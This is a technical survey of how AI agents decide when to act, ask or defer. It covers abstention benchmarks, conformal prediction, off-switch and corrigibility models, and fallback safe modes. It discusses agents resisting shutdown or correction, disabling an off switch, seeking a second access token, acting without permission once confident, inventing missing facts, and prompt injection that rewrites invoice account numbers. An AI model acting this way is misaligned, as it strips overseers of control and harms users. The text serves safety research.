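Developers who can't estimate $c$ or $h$ can use *selective prediction*, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The system handles only cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases it handles, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. Suppose an agent ranks 100 requests by confidence. If it handles the top 60, it makes one mistake, a risk of 1.7%. If it handles the top 90, it makes six, a risk of 6.7%. Plotting risk against coverage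 shows the developer how the error rate changes as the agent handles more requests. Lin and colleagues point out that for agents this curve leaves out the consequences of abstaining partway through a task, when the agent may have left work half done or taken steps it can't undo.

In *learning to defer*, the training objective also includes the error rate of the expert who would take over. A system trained this way may keep a hard case because the expert would do even worse. This makes sense when the doubt is about skill or facts. It carries over poorly to doubts about a mandate, because those depend on who may give permission, which an error rate doesn't measure. For example, a senior programmer who could resolve any merge conflict may have no authority to approve a deletion on the server.

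*Designing for Doubt* (2026) separates these cases by the kind of gap the agent faces. A *specification gap* is a missing piece of information, such as an empty required field, and calls for a targeted question. A *verification gap* is something the agent cannot confirm, such as whether a payment went through, and calls for one limited check. An *authority gap* arises when the next step would make a real commitment or a high-impact change and the user hasn't clearly approved that exact step. The agent should then pause before taking it. This last test doesn't require an estimate of $p$. It effectively assumes that $h$ is so large that only explicit approval is enough, which seems reasonable because $p$ is hard to estimate.

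### How well language models judge when to abstain

A developer could leave all of this to the model and tell it to ask when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models apply by default. Each model predicted a recorded outcome, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or which of two films a viewer had preferred. It then chose between implementing its prediction and escalating to a person. The researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that type, which let them vary $p$ directly. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

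The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, where the fitted line stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. By the formula, 53% is right if a mistake is about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano's 91% is right if it is about eleven times as bad. Nobody had told the models how bad either was. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold, so a developer who swaps one model for another may unknowingly change how often the agent asks.

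The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer counted as four times as bad as escalating, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without that information and 63.9% with it. Extended reasoning alone gave 61.9%, but extended reasoning combined with knowing the penalty gave 78.8%. Training the model on worked examples of the calculation raised this to nearly 100%, even on the film data, which the training had left out.

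However, when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the trained model made one up, typically 75% to 85%. At the same cost ratio of four, its decisions were right only 48% to 68% of the time. So a model can learn the arithmetic fairly easily, but getting $p$ is difficult, since real requests don't state the probability that the user meant the server.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models abstain when they lack what they need to answer. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for the weight or pointed out that it was missing. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

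Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. In two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, abstention was on average 24% lower than in the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting models reason for longer generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention flat or reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training teaches models to always give one. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

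Those models are old now, but reasoning training has the same effect in newer ones. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families and again found that the reasoning versions abstained less reliably. The reasoning versions also did worse than human participants. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't report it.

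Training can reduce this failure. When Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised reasoning that continued after the model had identified the gap, abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A harness could also use the doubt in a model's reasoning as a signal, regardless of the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their scoring, they detected more doubt but also got more false alarms, especially from a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

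Most of these questions are missing a fact, and doubt about a mandate is seldom so clear-cut. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) comes closer, with 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for robots. The six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the instruction. The second situation resembles the branch deletion, because the model can do something that fits the instruction and has to notice that another action would fit equally well. More reasoning effort made GPT 5.4 abstain less here too.

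*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents with tools. Each of its 263 tasks has one version that the agent should carry out and another with a single change that should make it refuse or ask. A model gets credit for a task only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always asks or never asks scores zero. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%.

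The breakdown by type of problem matters more for mandates. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% on tasks where the agent lacked the necessary tools, but 33.3% on tasks where the requested action was ambiguous, and no model exceeded 53.3% on the latter. Models thus seem much better at noticing that they can't do something than at noticing that they don't know which action the user wants.

The formula predicts that a careful agent will abstain more readily when an action would change something than when it would only produce a report. But Liu and colleagues found that models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of the others. This is a rough test, since some changes are harmless and some wrong reports are not, but it suggests that models take little account of $h$ unless made to. The harness can take $h$ into account because it has information on which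 tools delete, send or pay.

When the reason to stop emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Across generations, the Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points respectively, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. Whether newer models abstain better therefore seems to depend on what developers train for.

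### Conformal prediction

A harness can choose its cut-off from past cases without trusting the model's confidence. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for doing this. For a target error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 past requests for which the principal has confirmed what they meant. For each one, list the possible readings and record the model's confidence in the correct reading.
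2. Give each request a score of 1 minus that confidence. A high score means that the model put little weight on the correct reading.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with $n$ cases and error rate $\epsilon$, the cut-off is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
4. For a new request, score every reading in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off. If exactly one remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

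If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the harness keeps every reading to which the model assigns at least 25% confidence. For "clean up old branches", the model might assign 60% to the user's machine only, 30% to both the machine and the server, and 10% to the server only. The first two readings remain, so the agent asks whether the user meant the server as well.

The guarantee depends on the new request coming from the same source as the other 99. The score of its correct reading is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the agent keeps the correct reading. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A poor model tends to produce a higher cut-off, so the agent keeps more readings and asks more questions.

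*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that does this. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter is used as its confidence in that option. The robot acts if only one option passes the cut-off and otherwise asks a person to choose.

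The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler method that adds up the model's raw probabilities until they pass a set total. They tuned the simpler method to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo, so that they could compare how many questions each method required.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
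| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both experiments. It completed fewer of the kitchen tasks because the guarantee covers choosing a plan, not carrying it out. Meeting the target required many questions, and in the sorting task the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a household robot might ask less. With GPT-3.5, which is biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its kitchen planning target but asked in 86% of cases.

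KnowNo is more relevant to mandates than most work on uncertainty, because much of the uncertainty it deals with is about what the person wants. But it treats all mistakes equally. Putting the metal bowl in the microwave counts as much toward the 15% error allowance as putting an apple in the wrong bin. To follow the cost rule, a designer would have to set a lower error rate for the more harmful choices.

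Recent work applies the idea to language-model agents. In *Conf-Gen* (2026), a chatbot keeps asking for clarification until the question's ambiguity score meets a calibrated cut-off. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that it has asked enough before answering. A stricter guarantee required more questions. *Learn then Bet* (2026) learns readable rules for interrupting an agent during a run and uses an error budget to set the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

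### When the guarantees fail

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested the method when this assumption fails, using models that classify network traffic as normal or as a type of attack. Li calibrated each model on one dataset and ran it on traffic from another. In all 12 tests, the set of labels the method kept never included the correct one, even where the model's top guess was right 78% of the time.

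Those two figures are compatible. The model might be so confident on familiar traffic that the cut-off is set at 95%. If it then gives the correct label 80% on unfamiliar traffic, its guess is right, but the label falls below the cut-off and the set is empty. In Li's tests, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. A harness can detect this failure if it asks whenever the number of remaining options isn't exactly one, as KnowNo does. A rule that asked only when two or more options remained would miss it.

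However, unfamiliar situations don't always make a model less confident. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation, and a cut-off based on ordinary hacking exercises would have given no warning. Mandates also change in ways calibration data can't reflect. If a company adopts a new rule about shared branches, the readings confirmed last month describe permissions that no longer exist.

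Even when the cases do match, the guarantee holds only on average. If an agent serves many programmers and its cut-off keeps the correct reading 90% of the time overall, it could still discard that reading nearly every time for one programmer with unusual habits. The average can also hide dangerous actions. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined attacks in which text hidden in an email or web page changes what an agent does, for instance by replacing the account number on an invoice. They counted a violation whenever untrusted text changed a field of a tool call against the user's intent and the system let the call through.

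Fields that determine a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the fields in one set of tests. If a developer allows violations in 1% of all fields and they all fall on targets, about 8% of the targets can be wrong (0.01 / 0.12). In one benchmark that allowed violations in up to 10% of fields, a system had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

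Rahman and colleagues instead gave each type of field its own threshold and error budget. With a 1% budget for targets, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models tested. But the system also blocked much legitimate work, and utility was only 9.4% to 14.9%. These results also relied on a detector that could see the attacker's intended text, which a deployed system couldn't.

Separate thresholds need enough examples of each type. With $n$ calibration cases, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, so a 2% guarantee needs at least 49 cases. Fields containing credentials were rare, with at most 22 examples for any model, and the lowest error rate the method could guarantee for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Highly harmful actions are often rare too, so a harness will tend to have the least data where it needs the strictest threshold.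 Always asking before such actions seems more sensible than waiting to collect enough examples.

Long tasks weaken the guarantees further. If each of $K$ steps has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, the chance of at least one error can be as high as $K\epsilon$. The standard remedy is to divide the total allowed error rate among the steps. A 10% limit over twenty steps leaves 0.5% for each step, which requires at least 199 calibration cases per step and makes the agent ask many more questions.

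The success rates of individual steps don't determine the success rate of the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. KnowNo avoids this problem by treating a whole sequence of steps as one calibration case, scored by its least confident correct step. This works only if future tasks resemble the recorded sequences from start to finish.

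Lin and colleagues tested four models over as many as 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks, so a threshold that looks well calibrated overall may be too lax near the end.

Errors about a mandate probably cluster, because one misreading can affect everything that follows, so a harness that judges each step separately can go badly wrong. In the branch example, a harm of 50 spread evenly over 31 server branches is about 1.6 per branch, and the threshold for each deletion is 0.38. The agent's estimate of 0.4 passes that test 31 times in a row, although deleting all the branches together requires 0.98. The harness should therefore apply the formula to all the steps that depend on the same doubt, and ask before the first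 deletion.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Lin and colleagues discuss *intervention advantage*, a measure of how much better the outcome would be if someone stepped in now instead of letting the agent continue. An agent's doubt may be greatest after its last chance to change course, when asking can no longer prevent anything. Intervention advantage is therefore a better basis than a confidence score for deciding when to stop or ask, but researchers don't yet have standard ways to estimate it.

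## What an agent gains by deferring when it is unsure of its goal

A capable agent might have reasons to get round a threshold that its developer imposes, because most goals are easier to reach without interruptions. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and others have tried to design agents that have their own reason to let a person overrule them. They propose an agent that tries to do what the person wants but isn't sure what that is.

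### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action worth $U$ to a human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it and wants the best result for her. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

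A human who chooses well allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, while the better of the other two options is worth $\max(E[U],0)$, and

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[U],0).$$

The left side is never smaller because the human decides case by case, whereas a robot that doesn't wait has to make one choice to cover every case.

Suppose an agent believes that a deletion has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Asking the user and waiting has an expected value of 9, because the user allows the good deletion and stops the bad one. If the chance of a good result were only 40%, as in the branch example, acting would be worth −26 and doing nothing 0, but waiting would still be worth 4. So the agent has a reason to ask rather than abandon the deletion.

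This agent waits because the human's decision carries information about $U$, so nobody has to program it to obey. A switch that lightning might trip would provide no such information. If the human approved actions by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2 in the first example, and the agent would do better to act.

The incentive to defer depends on how unsure the agent is. With a 90% chance of a good result, the agent gains 5 by waiting. At 99% it gains 0.5, at 99.9% it gains 0.05, and an agent that is certain gains nothing. Making the agent as unsure as possible would make it less useful, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that too much uncertainty does more harm when the robot has many actions to choose from.

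In this game, the agent loses nothing by asking. If each question reduced its payoff, as in the threshold formula, waiting would be worthwhile only if the reduction were less than 5 per question.

The game also doesn't account for whether the agent has permission to act, because $U$ measures only how much the human would like the result. As before, a designer can correct for this by subtracting a fixed penalty for any unauthorised action.

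### Human error

The result assumes that the human knows $U$ and acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a counterexample: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

In the deletion example, suppose the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $9 - 14e$, which beats acting as long as she errs less than 36% of the time. This limit falls as the agent grows more confident. An agent that is 99% sure the deletion is good would overrule anyone who errs more than about 5% of the time, and at 99.9% the limit is about 0.5%.

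People probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the chance that the human allows an action at $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. With $\beta = 10$, she would approve the good deletion 73% of the time and the bad one 0.7% of the time, so waiting would be worth about 6.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

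Human error can also be a reason to disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a human's preferences from a series of orders. It proves that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of those preferences, does at least as well as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

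This treats an order only as evidence of what the human wants. Under a mandate, an order also determines what the agent is allowed to do. If a user tells an agent to keep a useless branch, the agent isn't allowed to delete it, even if the order is a mistake, because the branch belongs to the user.

### A wrong model of what the human wants

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when the agent's model contains a bug. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine assists a person whose goals it has to infer. In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on something only the human knows. One time in ten, a sign error makes the agent score the −50 outcome as +54.

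The faulty agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. The bug and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, no human strategy makes the expected result positive. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the agent expects more from continuing than from shutting down.

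If programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can do better. She recommends the safe action and shuts the agent down if it starts on the risky one. This yields a value of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9.

Carey then gives the faulty agent a route around the point where the switch works, and the agent takes it. Programmers could give the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then agents without the bug would shut down too. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. The agent would then be indifferent between shutting down and continuing once it reached the switch, so it would avoid the switch for even a trivial gain.

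One partial remedy is to give the agent a model that covers more of what the human might care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

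Milli and colleagues also designed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them some set of preferences in its model could explain. Unless it can explain nearly all of them, it keeps obeying. The test is a form of automatic downgrade, in which too many unexplained orders restrict the robot to plain obedience. The robot did better with the test than without it when its model lacked features, and equally well when the model was complete.

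Carey gives a counterexample to this too. If the robot can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, it will find every order easy to explain and then repeatedly carry out the worse action. An agent that represented "delete the local branch" and "delete the server branch" as the same action would pass the test in the same way. *Human Control* (2023) concludes more generally that an inaccurate prior (the agent's initial beliefs about what the human might want) undermines the human's ability to correct important errors.

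### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, while the agent knows whether its deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

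| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user can base her decision only on the version. On version 1.0, approving would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth +2, so she approves. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Thus even an agent that perfectly shares the goals of a perfectly rational user should sometimes act without permission.

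The agent could solve this problem by reporting which code it has. The user would then approve only the two good combinations, and waiting every time would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal.

Partial remedies are less reliable because they can make the agent wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the value from 1 to 4/3, but the agent waits less often under the best strategy. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an agent that always waits would hardly ever wait after adding one message to those it can send.

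In the file game, only facts are in doubt, since the user has already asked for the deletion. When permission is in doubt, the user is the one who can resolve it, but she may need facts that the agent has, such as which old branches hold colleagues' unmerged work. Deferring is therefore more useful when the agent reports those facts as it asks for permission.

Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about. For example, in the strategy worth 7/4, the agent runs code on someone's computer without asking, and the payoff table is wrong if that person minds.

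### Fully updated deference

The incentive to defer also disappears as the agent learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over it between the institute and Russell's group at Berkeley.

The argument starts from the fact that the agent defers only because the human's decision gives it information. But it could get the same information in other ways, such as reading her messages or watching what she does. Once it has learned all it can, her decision gives it no new information. The agent then averages over its remaining uncertainty and pursues the resulting goal just as it would pursue a fixed one. If the resulting goal differs from what she wants, she will try to stop the agent, and it will have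 no reason to let her.

An agent that foresees this may resist earlier. In the deletion example, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.6 to the agent. If it could disable its off switch, work out $U$ from her files and then decide, it would expect 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. The AI would have a reason to accept correction about the colour, but its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether people want the paperclips.

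Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent will stop deferring only once it is right, provided its initial beliefs include the true goal and it learns correctly. Overruling the human would then not harm her, and the only remaining problem would be Carey's, that the agent's model may be wrong. This reply seems correct, but defenders concede a lot by making it, because a wrong model is the main reason to want an off switch.

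An agent can stop deferring long before it has learned everything about its user. It only has to become confident, and its confidence can be mistaken.

Watching people may also leave doubt that an agent can remove only by asking. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an agent can infer when the same action is best under two different goals. A user who wants to delete only the local branches has to start on their own machine, while a user who wants to delete both the local and remote branches could equally well start in either place. If the agent considers the two goals equally likely and then sees a perfectly rational user start locally, the probability of "local only" rises to only two-thirds.

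Permission also differs usefully from a hidden preference because the user's reply can create it. If the user has never thought about the server, the agent has no existing answer to discover. However, an agent built only to satisfy predicted wishes would predict the reply and skip the question. The agent's doubt lasts only if the designer requires it to get an actual reply.

### Instructions written for a different setting

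The off-switch game assumes that the agent is unsure of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes where that doubt should come from. An engineer writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, with certain situations in mind. The robot should treat the formula as evidence of what the engineer wanted in those situations, and should not assume that it applies in others.

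In their example, the engineer expects a robot to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The robot then meets lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it in every setting the engineer considered, so the written reward is no evidence about lava. If the true reward is $r^*$, the probability that the engineer writes $\tilde r$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta V)$, where $V$ is how well the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produces in the *training* setting scores under $r^*$, and $\beta$ is how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over true rewards from the written one.

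Doubt about the reward doesn't change a robot's behaviour by itself, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if it were certain of the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. They tested it on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava, after training maps with none. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while the robot that doubted it mostly went around. This worked even when the robot had no lava sensor and had to rely on 50 raw measurements. Both robots did worse when software first classified each square as one of the familiar terrains. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The doubting robot had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classified map, which made it harder to work out where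 the written reward was unreliable.

Planning for the worst also requires a baseline to compare with, and this baseline determines what the robot falls back on when it is unsure. If staying at the starting point scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot tends to stay put when its estimates vary widely. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did better with its typical training behaviour as the baseline.

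Of the formal models here, this one comes closest to mandate uncertainty. A programmer who has only worked alone might say "clean up old branches" without meaning anything in particular about a shared server. The method would correctly make the agent unsure about the server while leaving it confident about the local branches. But it assumes that the agent knows which situations the programmer had in mind, and that at least one of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

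The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be key to fixing this. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that query the user about states with high uncertainty.

### Handing control to a mentor

In other models, the agent has a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. Researchers use these models to study how safe the agent can be without asking the mentor for help indefinitely.

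*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works. If the agent is 95% pessimistic, it takes the most probable hypotheses until their probabilities add up to just over 95%, then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward under any of them is highest. Before each action, it also samples one hypothesis about the world and one about how a mentor behaves. It defers to the mentor if, under the sampled hypotheses, the mentor's expected reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case expected reward is zero whatever it does.

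Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it the event was bad. This is because, for any such event, some hypothesis matches the real world perfectly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can rule out that hypothesis in advance, so a pessimistic enough agent always takes it into account.

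This requires very high pessimism. The chance of failure is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $\beta$ is now the degree of pessimism and $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the hypothesis that the event ends all reward. If $w$ is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires pessimism of 99.999%. The proofs also assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour. The results on performance and handing over hold only in the long run, with no deadline. The ideal agent also requires far too much computation to run except in very simple settings.

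The guarantee depends on whether an action has a precedent, which is only loosely related to whether the mandate permits it. Once the mentor has deleted one server branch, deleting server branches has a precedent, and the guarantee no longer covers it. Meanwhile, a clearly authorised action may have no precedent.

The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also studies an agent whose mentor guides its exploration, and its results don't assume that the mentor is near optimal. But a safety guarantee for an agent that copies or defers to someone is only as good as that person's judgement.

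Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreversible mistakes. Most learning algorithms try things and keep the average loss low, which doesn't help if one mistake is fatal. They instead multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its overall chance. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

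The first result is that, in general, any agent either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Under that assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which two quantities go to zero as the number of steps grows: the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor, and the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's. The number of questions can still grow while their share falls. If it equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

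Both results rely on *local generalisation*, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, using the mentor's action for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$, for some constant $L$.

This assumption is hard to satisfy for permissions, because two deletion commands can differ by one word when only one of them is authorised. It could still hold if some description of the situations, such as one that records who owns each branch, puts those commands far apart. The algorithm doesn't have to know which description that is. The mentor's policy also has to stay fixed, but principals change their minds.

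A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to environments where each action affects later situations and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. These conditions are closer to those of an agent working on a live server. The algorithm's total shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so both become negligible per step.

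### Downgrades imposed from outside

Together, these results give an agent a good reason to accept a narrower role when it represents its doubt accurately, the person it defers to knows more about the disputed point, and asking takes little time or effort. They also support letting the agent ask less often as it learns from the answers, provided that its permissions don't change. A developer could use them to justify training agents to keep several readings of an instruction in mind.

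The gains from deferring don't justify relying on the agent's own incentive to defer as the main safeguard. That incentive is weakest when the agent is confident, and a confidently wrong agent is the one that most needs stopping. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. If it had acted on that belief, it would have calculated almost no gain from waiting.

A harness can withdraw the delete command whether or not the agent expects to gain from deferring. In Carey's game, the hard-coded override worked even though the agent with the sign error expected to lose by shutting down. Relying on the agent's incentive to defer requires a correct model of everything the human might care about, but the override requires only one correct component, which Carey argues should be small and simple enough to verify. A rule that blocks deletions on a shared server until the user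 approves them is very simple, though deciding when it should apply is harder.

The agent's incentives still matter, because an agent that expects to lose from a downgrade has a reason to look for a way around it, such as a second access token. The person who takes over still has to decide well. An indiscriminate rule can also reduce value. In the file game, forcing the agent to wait every time without saying which code it has reduces the value from 7/4 to 1.

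## Reduced modes and the switch in spacecraft and robots

Taking a command away from an agent makes things safer only if the agent can operate safely without it. Engineers who build spacecraft, aircraft and robots have designed fallback modes for decades. Their methods help with choosing a fallback mode, switching to it in time, and deciding when to switch back, but they don't help much with detecting doubt about a mandate.

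### Safe mode

A spacecraft near Saturn can't wait for advice before responding to an emergency, because its radio signals take well over an hour to reach Earth. Most spacecraft therefore have a *safe mode* for problems that their own software can't resolve. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the version used at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. The spacecraft cancels its current sequence of commands, turns off non-essential equipment, points itself so that it neither overheats nor freezes, switches to an antenna that doesn't need precise aiming, and waits for instructions.

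NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) sets requirements for such a mode, and most of them would suit an agent. The spacecraft must be able to respond from any configuration, because a fault can occur at any time. It must then stay safe for about two weeks without help from the ground. The mode should be simple, with non-essential equipment and processes off. Entering it by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft. JPL (2025) keeps the rule about mistaken entry in its current design principles because "false alarms are inevitable", and still gives 14 days as a typical duration.

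An agent that must operate without help also can't get new permission, so its reduced mode should include only actions the principal has already allowed. Suppose a harness responds to a doubtful deletion by copying the server's branches to an outside storage service. This keeps the branches safe but puts colleagues' unreleased work in a place nobody approved, which creates a new doubt about the mandate.

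The requirement to work from any configuration is also harder to meet than it looks. When the harness steps in, the agent may be holding a lock that stops colleagues from saving their work, or running computers rented by the hour. Blocking the agent's next command neither releases the lock nor shuts down the computers. The reduced mode has to be tolerable until the user returns, which may be after a weekend.

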